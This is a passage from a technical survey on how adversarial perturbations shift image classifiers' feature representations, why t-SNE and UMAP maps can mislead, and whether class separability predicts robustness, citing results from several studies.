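The shift seen in the penultimate features builds up over earlier layers. Su and colleagues computed clean class means at several depths and classified images by the nearest mean at each depth. In the early layers of a standard network, perturbed images were about as tightly clustered as clean ones, and this method labelled about 40% of the perturbed images correctly, in both the training and test sets. The network itself labelled none of the perturbed training images correctly.

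As with Sun and colleagues' votes among middle layers, the 40% is not a robust accuracy for the early-layer rule, because the attack targeted the whole network's output. The finding that these rules did better in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones is also hard to interpret, because each network faced perturbations made against its own output.

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, had already followed this drift through a 16-layer VGG network. At each of four depths, they gave each image the label of its nearest clean neighbour. They also mapped the drift with t-SNE. The table shows the nearest-neighbour accuracy for MNIST handwritten digits. The perturbed images were made with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255.

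| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Perturbed | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% |

The network's own accuracy on the perturbed images was 19.9%. Clean accuracy stayed high at every depth, so the drop reflects the movement of the perturbed features, not a general weakness of the later layers. PGD at the same budget lowered accuracy more at earlier layers, to 18.5% at layer 7 and 4.8% at layer 13. How well perturbed inputs can be separated by true label therefore depends on the layer and the attack, even within one network.

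Asadi and colleagues also tried to repair the features by replacing the correlations between a layer's channels with those of a clean reference image. Doing this at layer 13 raised accuracy under FGSM to 91.1%. But accuracy depended on the reference image. It was 91.4% with the nearest neighbour in pixel space, 19.6% with the nearest neighbour at layer 13, and 90.5% with a random image of the correct class. The reference image probably supplied much of the class information, so the repair is not good evidence that the perturbed features had kept it.

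### When every class moves the same way

Ordinary image corruption moves class means differently. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, studied a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs altered by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. They split the features of a corrupted image $\tilde x$ from class $c$ into four parts:

$$h(\tilde x) = h(x) + \Delta_G + \Delta_c + \delta$$

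Here $\Delta_G$ is the shift of the global mean, $\Delta_c$ is the additional shift of the class mean, and $\delta$ is whatever remains for that image. Under the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted features was −0.44. Subtracting the shared shift $\Delta_G$ raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the class shift as well raised it only to 0.64. Most of the change in direction was therefore common to all classes. (This noise is far stronger than the noise that barely affected Su and colleagues' networks.)

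A shared shift is easy to correct without labels. Murphy and colleagues estimated it from the corrupted images and moved their features so that the mean was back at the origin, where the clean mean of a collapsed network should be in theory. With one batch of 64 images, this raised accuracy across the corruptions from 55.6% to 59.2%. An estimate from a single class also improved accuracy on the other 999 classes. The gain is modest, so much of the damage must come from the parts of the shift that differ between images.

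This correction would do almost nothing against the targeted attack in Su and colleagues' experiment. If each class moves exactly to the mean of the next, its shift is $\mu_{c+1}-\mu_c$, and the average over the full cycle is

$$\Delta_G = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c(\mu_{c+1}-\mu_c) = 0$$

The global mean can stay where it was even when every class moves to the wrong place. An untargeted attack that favours a few labels shifts the global mean, but subtracting that shift would not restore the classes, because it would move all the features by the same amount and each class needs a different correction.

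## Latent visualisations and what they can show

Many papers on adversarial perturbations include a picture of the feature space, usually a scatter plot of clean and perturbed images with one dot per image and one colour per class. Reducing each image's 512 features to two coordinates loses most of the information. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbouring points together, but they discard much of what the earlier measurements described: how far apart the classes are, how widely each one spreads, and how far out its outliers lie.

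### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, converts distances into similarities. It centres a Gaussian on each feature vector $h_i$ and computes the share of similarity that every other point receives:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

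The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, which is typically between 5 and 50. t-SNE adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point to reach that number, and then averages the two directions: $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points. On the map, where point $i$ has position $y_i$, similarity follows a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

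Gradient descent then moves the map points to minimise $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Separating two neighbours increases this sum much more than placing two distant points close together does.

The adjustable widths remove information about density. Suppose one class is an exact copy of another, enlarged tenfold, and the two are far apart. Each $\sigma_i$ in the larger class is then ten times as large, so the similarities within the two classes are identical and nothing in them makes t-SNE draw one class larger than the other. An attack that spread a class out tenfold might therefore not be visible on the map.

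Distances between clusters in the map also don't reliably reflect distances in feature space. Suppose 30 images share one feature vector and 30 others share another, at a distance $D$ from the first. With the perplexity fixed at 40, $\sigma_i$ grows in proportion to $D$, so an image's similarity to each member of the other group is always about 0.10 times its similarity to each member of its own. If $r$ is the distance between the groups in the map, the map fits perfectly when $1/(1+r^2)$ equals that ratio, which gives $r \approx 2.9$ whether $D$ is 1 or 1,000.

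t-SNE measures similarity between points in the map with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is heavy-tailed in the strict sense of probability theory. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to relieve crowding. In ten dimensions the volume within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^{10}$, but on a plane the area grows only as $r^2$, so the plane has too little room for all the points at moderate distances. The heavy tail lets t-SNE place these points much further out.

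We can estimate how much this stretches distances by setting $\sigma_i=1$, ignoring the normalising sums and matching the two similarity functions. A feature distance $d$ then becomes a map distance of $\sqrt{e^{d^2/2}-1}$, so distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 0.8, 2.5, 9.4 and 55. A long tail on a t-SNE map is therefore no evidence of a long tail in the features. *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* describes a version of t-SNE with an adjustable kernel tail. Making that tail heavier than usual splits the map of the same data into finer clusters.

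### How UMAP differs

UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. As *UMAP* (2018) explains, the link from point $i$ to a neighbour at distance $d_{ij}$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ makes the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$. UMAP merges the two directions into $w_{ij}+w_{ji}-w_{ij}w_{ji}$ and arranges the points on the plane by letting linked points attract each other and randomly sampled pairs repel. A setting called min-dist controls how tightly the points may pack.

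Much of the information loss follows from the weight formula. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, so an outlier 100 units from its nearest neighbour is linked to it as strongly as a point 1 unit from its own. Adding the same constant to every distance changes none of the weights. Dense and sparse regions receive the same total weight per point, which hides differences in spread. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a variant, densMAP, that tries to preserve density.

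Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) complain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that practitioners frequently use these maps to study relationships between clusters, even though the maps often misrepresent the distances between clusters.

### The proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed an early phase of the optimisation and tried to prove that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) pointed out that their result showed only that each cluster shrinks, which does not rule out the clusters collapsing into each other. It then proved a fuller guarantee for a broad family of well-separated clusters.

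Someone looking at a map needs the reverse guarantee, that clusters on the map imply well-separated clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that no such guarantee exists. They measure separation mainly with the silhouette score. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the dataset's score is the average over its points. A score near 1 means wide separation and a score near 0 means almost none.

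Their theorem states that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, another dataset has a score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the similarities and the maps stay the same. A classical theorem guarantees that points with the new distances exist. For example, if points are 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between clusters, the score is 0.67. With $C = 1{,}000$, the distances become 31.64 and 31.76, and the score falls to 0.004.

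The proof is correct, but it applies to image features only approximately. The construction needs $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points because it moves each point in its own direction. Steinberg and Munro's 9,276 test images would need 9,275 dimensions, but the images' features have 512. Independent Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions has a similar effect, adding nearly the same amount to every squared distance, with a variation of about 6% from pair to pair.

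Classes can have a low silhouette score without overlapping. The extra distance lies in directions that carry no class information, so the best classifier would ignore them, as it ignored the second axis in the earlier two-feature example. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the same property may help t-SNE filter out high-dimensional noise. A clear gap on the map can therefore reflect a real difference between classes while greatly overstating the distance between them.

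When all points are almost equally far apart, as often happens in high dimensions, t-SNE maps become very unstable. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by 1% or less. Different changes produced very different maps.

A single extra point can do similar damage. In one experiment, t-SNE displayed 400 points drawn from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions as two clusters. When one point was added at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. In a collection of 2,225 news articles, adding 220 points between clusters could halve the map's silhouette score. Perturbed features that lie between two classes might likewise change how the clean classes look in any map fitted to clean and perturbed images together.

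t-SNE pulls distant outliers towards the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by its gap from the other points, divided by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. In a large dataset, no finished t-SNE map can have a ratio above about 3.27, however extreme the outlier. One passage in the paper puts the limit near 3.6, but this looks like a slip. In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed inside the main body of points. Li and Li's perturbed images might therefore look ordinary on a t-SNE map, even though some lie 10 standard deviations out on the last principal components.

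The theorems cover only t-SNE. In experiments, UMAP was similarly unstable with nearly equidistant points and tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. A single added point did less harm, however.

### Opposite pictures of the same features

To test how much the choice of projection method matters for adversarial perturbations, Steinberg and Munro projected the features of their 9,276 CIFAR-10 images, clean and perturbed, to two dimensions with several methods. The table shows the nearest-neighbour agreement on each map, averaged over 100 runs with different random seeds. Agreement is the share of perturbed images whose closest clean point belongs to the class that the network now predicts.

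| Method | Fitted to | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Clean and perturbed | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| Parametric UMAP | Clean and perturbed | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| t-SNE | Clean and perturbed | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP | Clean only | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA | Clean and perturbed | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA | Clean only | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
| UMAP | Clean only | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

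On the ordinary UMAP map, almost every BIM image lands next to clean members of the class the network mistakes it for. On the map fitted to clean data alone, BIM images seem to land almost anywhere, since their matching score is close to the roughly 0.1 expected by chance among ten equal classes. The network, images and features are the same in both cases.

Parametric UMAP, which trains a small neural network to do the mapping, scored 0.977 for BIM when fitted to the same clean data, so leaving the perturbed images out of the fit does not account for the second result. The cause must be how ordinary UMAP placed the new points, which Steinberg and Munro do not explain.

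PCA scored poorly because a two-dimensional plot can lose most of the variance between class means. If ten class means form the simplex of neural collapse, their variance is spread equally over nine directions, and any two of these hold only 22% of it. Classes that are far apart in the features can then overlap in the plot.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Steinberg and Munro did not report the same score in the full 512 dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the agreement was already present in the features. A two-dimensional map can separate classes better than the original data does. When van der Maaten and Hinton classified 6,000 handwritten digits by their nearest neighbour, the error was 5.75% with the original pixels and 5.13% with a two-dimensional t-SNE map. The FGSM scores also appear to include the 17.2% of images on which the attack failed. UMAP can easily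 agree with the network on these images because they can stay in their own class. Even if it agreed on all of them, it would still have agreed on 83% of the successful attacks.

CW stops soon after the label changes, so the nearest clean point to a CW image may well belong to the image's true class. This could explain the low scores for CW, which Steinberg and Munro suspected might reflect a problem with the measure. On the parametric map fitted to clean data, airplane images perturbed by CW gathered just outside the airplane cluster, and some lay in an area with few clean points.

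Classes also differed in where their perturbed images went. Under FGSM, many airplanes landed between the airplane and bird clusters, automobiles mostly filled the truck cluster, and birds scattered most widely. Some airplanes landed in the ship cluster under both FGSM and BIM, but the two attacks put them on opposite sides of it. This suggests that the attacks leave different features even when they produce the same wrong label. A classifier trained to tell the two attacks apart in the full feature space could test this.

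### Where clean and perturbed copies part

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) drew separate t-SNE maps for many layers of two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, one designed by people and one by an evolutionary search. Both networks classified about 94% of clean images correctly, but almost none of the images perturbed by a PGD variant from AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or 0.5 in $L_2$.

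Their overlap score compares each clean image with its own perturbed copy. The pair overlaps if, on the map, the copy is closer to the original than the nearest clean image of another class is. This measure is different from the class overlap defined earlier.

In the early layers, nearly all pairs overlapped. In the hand-designed network, the overlap score fell sharply in the last of three groups of layers. It was almost zero after that group's first block for $L_\infty$ and after its second for $L_2$. In the evolved network, the $L_2$ score stayed high until close to the output, but this later separation did not make the network more robust.

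The $L_\infty$ score in the evolved network fell at one early layer, recovered to almost 1 and then dropped to zero. The early dip may be real, because distances between activations can shrink again in later layers. Valentim and colleagues drew ten maps per layer, each from a different random half of the test images, so a single bad map is unlikely to explain the dip. But t-SNE could have distorted that layer's activations in a similar way each time. The score uses only distances, so computing it directly on the activations would show whether the dip is real.

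At the last layer, the clean images formed one cluster per true class, while the perturbed images formed clusters of mixed true classes. We would expect this if the network now gives the images in each mixed cluster the same wrong label, but the map can't confirm it because its colours show only true labels. The overlap score was almost zero at this layer, so the perturbed copies had moved away from their originals. The score doesn't show whether they had joined the clean images of another class or moved to a region of their own.

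Valentim and colleagues used one trained network of each design and could not reproduce the results when they retrained the hand-designed one. The exact layers where the copies diverge may therefore depend on how the network was trained.

### Are perturbed images mixed with clean ones?

In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) used UMAP to look at whole groups of images instead of pairs. They trained two small networks on MNIST digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD, CW and two attacks that minimise the $L_1$ and $L_0$ norms. They also made "rubbish" images, which look like noise but which the network assigns to a class with at least 95% confidence.

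In the UMAP maps, the perturbed images were mixed with clean test images on most layers. Some separation appeared towards the last layers, most clearly for PGD. The rubbish images stood apart on every layer, so UMAP could show a difference between groups when it was large enough.

Pócoš and colleagues then checked the mixing in the full activation space with the soft nearest-neighbour loss. If $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, either clean or perturbed, and $b$ is the number of images,

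$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_i \log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activations of whichever layer they examined. The fraction is the share of an image's nearby weight that comes from its own group. The loss is about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for two equal-sized groups that are well mixed, and near zero for two that are far apart. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They chose the $T$ that minimises the loss, which favours finding a separation.

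The losses agreed with the maps. Perturbed images were well mixed with test images through most of each network and separated a little towards the end, with PGD images separating earliest. The change was gradual in the fully connected MNIST network and came in the last few layers of the convolutional one. Rubbish images were almost completely separate from test images. Pócoš and colleagues did not compute the loss for CIFAR-10 because choosing $T$ can be unstable in high dimensions.

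Perturbed images that are mixed with clean images may be mixed with the wrong class. For perturbed images that had moved from one class to another, Pócoš and colleagues counted how many of the nearest training images belonged to each of the two classes. In the early layers, most neighbours came from the true class. For PGD on CIFAR-10, almost all came from the wrong class after several layers. Under CW and the $L_1$ attack, most neighbours often still came from the true class even near the last hidden layer.

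These counts come from the full activation space. They suggest that Steinberg and Munro's CW scores were low because many CW images stay close to their true class, although the networks were different.

The neighbour counts also help to reconcile the two layerwise studies. A perturbed image of a cat can move far from its original, as Valentim and colleagues found, and still be surrounded by clean images, because its neighbours are now clean images of dogs.

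### Numbers to report beside a map

A PCA plot can prove that groups are separate, but not that they overlap. Each coordinate of the plot is a linear function of the features, so if a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full feature space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in the directions that PCA left out.

A t-SNE or UMAP map cannot provide such proof in either direction. Apparent groups are a reason to measure the features themselves, preferably after checking that the groups persist across random seeds, perplexities, and fits with and without the perturbed images. The table lists common readings of a map and a way to test each.

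| Apparent finding | How the map could mislead | What to measure in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images land in a wrong class | The map can be tidier than the features | Nearest-neighbour agreement and nearest-class-mean accuracy in all dimensions |
| A class spreads out or grows a tail | The heavy-tailed kernel stretches moderate distances | Within-class variance and tail quantiles, before and after the attack |
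| Two classes move apart or merge | Gaps between clusters are not to scale | Distance between class means relative to the covariance, and the error of a trained rule on fresh data |
| Clean and perturbed images separate | Tiny differences in distance can produce clusters | Accuracy of a clean-versus-perturbed probe on fresh images, with random noise of the same length as a control |

Some summaries don't require a map. For example, the k* distribution records how far down each point's list of nearest neighbours the first member of another class appears.

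Papers that propose new training losses often include t-SNE plots of clean features as evidence of better separation. Even a faithful plot would not show whether the network is robust. In Steinberg and Munro's work, clean images formed a neat cluster for each class, although the network had almost no robustness to BIM.

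## Comparisons across networks: does separability track robustness?

Two networks can label clean images equally well and still arrange their features differently. If separability protects a network, networks with better-separated features should lose less accuracy under attack. Researchers test this by computing a geometric score for several networks and comparing it with a measure of robustness. Different scores describe different groups of points, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

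### Clusterability and corrupted images

*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) compared ten convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Clean accuracy ranged from 56.4% for AlexNet to 81.2% for the transformer DeiT-S.

They measured how well the features of clean images fall into their true classes when the algorithm that groups them has no labels. The algorithm, k-means, divides the features into a fixed number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. Ho and colleagues then paired clusters with classes in the way that gave the most correct assignments. The share of correctly assigned images is the clustering accuracy. They divided it by clean accuracy to get a clusterability score, and defined robustness as a similar ratio:

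$$p = \frac{\text{clustering accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}, \qquad \text{robustness} = \frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The corrupted images came from a version of ImageNet-C with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. AlexNet had a clusterability of 0.26 and a robustness of 0.36, while DeiT-S had 0.85 and 0.71.

Across the 12 networks, clusterability explained 83% of the variance in robustness ($R^2 = 0.83$). Ho and colleagues also computed Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Overall, $\tau$ was 0.79, which means that clusterability and robustness gave the same order for 59 of the 66 pairs. It was 0.82 at four of the five severities.

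Clean accuracy is an obvious confound, because a more accurate network may also have more separable features and be more robust. The published accuracies are enough to repeat the calculation with clean accuracy as the only predictor, and to leave out AlexNet and the two VGG networks, which are by far the least robust.

| Predictor of robustness to corruption | $R^2$, 12 networks | $\tau$, 12 networks | $R^2$, without the three least robust | $\tau$, without the three least robust |
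|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability $p$ | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Clean accuracy orders 56 of the 66 pairs correctly, so the advantage of clusterability comes down to three pairs. Without the three least robust networks, the two predictors explain about the same share of the variance, though clusterability still ranks the networks better. (Both ratios have clean accuracy as their denominator, which can create a correlation by itself, but clean accuracy varies too little here for this to matter much.)

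A fairer test compares networks with similar clean accuracy. Four of the 12 networks have clean accuracies between 73.5% and 74.6%. In five of the six pairs among these four, the network with the higher clustering accuracy also keeps more of its clean accuracy on corrupted images. DeiT-Tiny, for example, has a clustering accuracy of 57.4% and keeps 63% of its clean accuracy, compared with 48.9% and 55% for DenseNet-121. In the remaining pair, NASNet-A-Mobile has a lower clustering accuracy than DenseNet-121 (41.0%) but keeps more of its clean accuracy (57%). Clusterability therefore seems to give some information about robustness that clean accuracy does not. But DeiT-Tiny, the best of the four on both measures, is also the only transformer among them, so architecture may explain part of the result.

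Ho and colleagues also tried other scores, including purity, which labels each cluster with its most common class and measures the share of images that match. Purity does not penalise splitting a class into many small clusters, and it reaches 100% if every image forms its own cluster. A second clustering algorithm, which sets the number of clusters automatically, gave DenseNet-121 a purity of 80.5% but a clustering accuracy of only 16.8%. Multiplying the purities from the two algorithms and dividing by clean accuracy produced the highest $R^2$, 0.87. This was the best of several scores tried on the same 12 networks, so it needs to be tested on others.

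A more direct measure of class separation did much worse. Ho and colleagues computed

$$\Delta = (\mu_{\mathrm{intra}} + \sigma_{\mathrm{intra}}) - (\mu_{\mathrm{inter}} + \sigma_{\mathrm{inter}})$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between images of the same class (intra) or of different classes (inter). A low $\Delta$ should mean good separation, but it gave an $R^2$ of only 0.27 and a $\tau$ of 0.48. They concluded that such distances are not a suitable indicator of robustness.

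The correlation may be weak because of how $\Delta$ is defined. $\Delta$ is a difference between raw distances, so it changes when all features are rescaled, although robustness does not. This matters when comparing networks whose feature counts range from 192 to 4,096. The formula also adds $\sigma_{\mathrm{inter}}$ to the distance between classes, so a network gets a better score if some classes are very close together and others very far apart. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that class overlap is irrelevant.

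### The same networks under attack

Robustness to corruption differs from adversarial robustness because corruptions such as fog and blur aren't chosen to exploit a particular network. Su and colleagues' networks, for example, tolerated random noise but failed under attack.

Ho and colleagues therefore ran separate tests with DeepFool and FGSM at a range of budgets, using the combined purity score as the predictor. $R^2$ was 0.66 for DeepFool and 0.44 for FGSM at intermediate budgets. The correlation was weaker at small budgets, where all the networks keep most of their accuracy, and at large budgets, where they all lose it.

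If the 12 networks were independent, the usual approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.89 for the DeepFool correlation and 0.02 to 0.80 for the FGSM correlation. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 12 include two VGGs, two ResNets and two DeiTs, and networks of the same family tend to behave alike. Quoting the correlation from the range of budgets where it was strongest also overstates how well the score tracks robustness.

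None of the 12 networks had adversarial training. The test therefore compares how quickly undefended networks fail as a small perturbation budget grows, and it cannot show whether clusterability would distinguish a robust network from an undefended one. Both attacks are also weaker than AutoAttack. A correlation across these networks can make the score worth studying further, but it doesn't show that separability causes robustness, because the networks also differ in accuracy, design and training method.

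### Robust networks with less separated classes

Comparisons that include adversarially trained networks suggest the opposite. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) measured separability by ranking all other images by distance from a given image and recording the rank of the first one from a different class. The $k^*$ value is this rank divided by the number of images in the given image's class. It is close to 1 for an image deep inside a well-separated class. With 50 test images in each ImageNet class, the lowest possible value is 0.02, which means that the nearest neighbour belongs to another class.

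Kotyan and colleagues call a class "fractured" if the skewness of its $k^*$ values is above 0.5, meaning the values bunch at the low end. A class is "clustered" if the skewness is below −0.5, meaning they bunch at the high end, and "overlapped" if it lies in between. The table shows their results for clean images, with distances measured between logits and images grouped by true label.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean $k^*$ | Fractured classes, of 1,000 | Clustered classes |
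|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.15% | 0.12 | 935 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 65.28% | 0.07 | 975 | 5 |
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 81.41% | 0.26 | 650 | 215 |
| WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 69.22% | 0.11 | 895 | 39 |
| ViT-B | Standard | 75.53% | 0.26 | 652 | 199 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 72.88% | 0.15 | 823 | 94 |

The adversarially trained version had the lower mean $k^*$ in all three designs. With only three pairs, all the differences would go in the same direction one time in four if either direction were equally likely. Lower clean accuracy could also explain part of the difference, because accuracy and mean $k^*$ generally rose together in these experiments. It probably does not explain all of it, because the two versions of ViT-B differ by less than three percentage points in accuracy, but the mean $k^*$ is 42% lower in the adversarially trained one.

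One also cannot identify a robust network by its score alone. The robust ViT-B has a higher mean $k^*$ than the standard ResNet-50. The choice of layer also affects the results. When Kotyan and colleagues used the penultimate features of the standard ResNet-50 instead of its logits, the number of fractured classes fell from 935 to 837, which is more than the difference between the standard and robust versions.

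A low $k^*$ does not establish that a class has broken into several separate clusters, although the word "fractured" suggests it has. If two large classes have the same distribution, each successive neighbour is equally likely to come from either class, so $k^*$ equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$. The skewness of this distribution is about 2.1, and both classes would count as fractured even though neither has broken apart. The classes in the robust networks may therefore mix more at their edges, rather than being in more pieces. That would fit the TRADES networks, which became robust on their training images without gathering each class at its mean.

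Kotyan and colleagues also attacked both versions of ResNet-50 with PGD. They again grouped the perturbed images by true label.

| Budget | Standard: accuracy | Standard: mean $k^*$ | Standard: fractured classes | Robust: accuracy | Robust: mean $k^*$ | Robust: fractured classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 0.06 | 980 | 51.29% | 0.05 | 983 |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.05 | 986 | 36.68% | 0.04 | 990 |
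| 8/255 | 0.03% | 0.04 | 996 | 16.69% | 0.03 | 996 |

Fragmentation grew with the perturbation budget in both networks. Their fragmentation scores were almost the same at each budget, even though at 2/255 one network classified about half of the images correctly and the other got none right. If anything, the standard network seems slightly less fragmented.

Even a single network can have very different accuracies at the same degree of fragmentation. With strong Gaussian noise instead of an attack, the standard ResNet-50 also had a mean $k^*$ of 0.06 but still classified 56.53% of the images correctly.

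Five of the standard network's classes counted as clustered under the 2/255 attack, although its accuracy was zero. The images in each class had evidently moved together to the wrong place, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs trading places. A stronger attack can increase this effect. On a smaller set of 1,280 photographs in 16 broad classes, the standard network's mean $k^*$ for cars fell from 0.45 with no attack to 0.18 at 2/255, then rose to 0.29 at 4/255 and 0.36 at 8/255.

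Separability tracks robustness better across the classes of a single robust network. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 2/255, average accuracy was 50.6% for the 983 fractured classes and about 90.6% for the other 17. Part of this relation holds by construction, because the perturbed logits determine both the predicted label and $k^*$, and images correctly given the same label tend to have similar logits. A better test would use each class's clean $k^*$ values to predict how well it withstands the attack.

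### Can geometry and accuracy rank defences in opposite orders?

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report that robust accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits each. Three had no defence, and the other 45 were adversarially trained, one for each combination of three attacks, five budgets and three random seeds.

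Their scores ignore classes and compare clean images with their own perturbed copies. The normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed features, relative to the typical distance between two clean images:

$$d_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_i\,\lVert h(x_i+\delta_i) - h(x_i)\rVert_2}{\mathrm{median}_{i,j}\,\lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j)\rVert_2}$$

Neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed images whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. A third score, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much the overall distribution of perturbed images differs from that of clean images. The MMD would be zero if an attack swapped the classes exactly, so a low value does not rule out a severe attack.

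All three attacks take a single step based on the gradient $g$ of the loss. FGSM adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the $L_2$ attack adds $\epsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$. The third adds $\epsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_\infty$, scaling the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches the limit $\epsilon$. Ismalej and colleagues call this the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but FGSM also has an $L_\infty$ limit, so "max-scaled" is a clearer name.

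When each network faced the attack it had trained on at the largest budget (32/255 for FGSM and the max-scaled attack, 2.0 for the $L_2$ attack), the networks trained on the max-scaled attack lost the least accuracy, 0.173, compared with 0.326 for FGSM and 0.398 for $L_2$. Yet they had the largest average displacement of the three defences, 0.233, and the lowest neighbour recovery, 0.30.

The accuracy comparison is uneven because the attacks differ greatly in strength. If the loss were linear over such small distances, FGSM would raise it by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ and the max-scaled attack by

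$$\epsilon\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g\rVert_\infty} \;\le\; \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

The inequality holds because each $g_i^2$ is at most $|g_i|\,\lVert g\rVert_\infty$. At the largest budget, the average perturbation had an $L_2$ length of 2.63 under FGSM and 0.64 under the max-scaled attack. At 8/255, an undefended network lost 0.232 of its accuracy to FGSM and 0.055 to the max-scaled attack. Training on FGSM removed 55% of the accuracy loss from FGSM, while training on the max-scaled attack removed 20% of the accuracy loss from that attack.

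The displacement of 0.233 and the recovery of 0.30 are averages over all three attacks, but the accuracy ranking uses only each network's own attack. The table treats accuracy and displacement the same way at the largest budget. A loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack.

| Training | Loss, own attack | Loss, average of three attacks | Loss, FGSM | Displacement, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
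| FGSM | 0.326 | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.206 |
| $L_2$ | 0.398 | 0.316 | 0.412 | about 0.25 |
| Max-scaled | 0.173 | 0.520 | 0.721 | 0.300 |
| No defence | – | 0.679 | 0.856 | 0.414 |

Accuracy and displacement rank the networks in the same order when all are tested with FGSM, and also at 8/255 and 16/255. Averaging the losses over the three attacks gives the same order. The networks trained on the max-scaled attack look best only when each defence is tested with a different attack. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks differ in strength and that using a common attack can make accuracy and geometry agree, but they still treat the opposite rankings as evidence that the two capture different aspects of robustness.

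A smaller difference remains under a common attack. Under FGSM at the largest budget, training on the max-scaled attack reduced accuracy loss by 16% and feature displacement by 28%, relative to the undefended network. Features can therefore move less without a matching gain in accuracy, as expected if only movement towards a decision boundary matters.

#### The effect of the embedding

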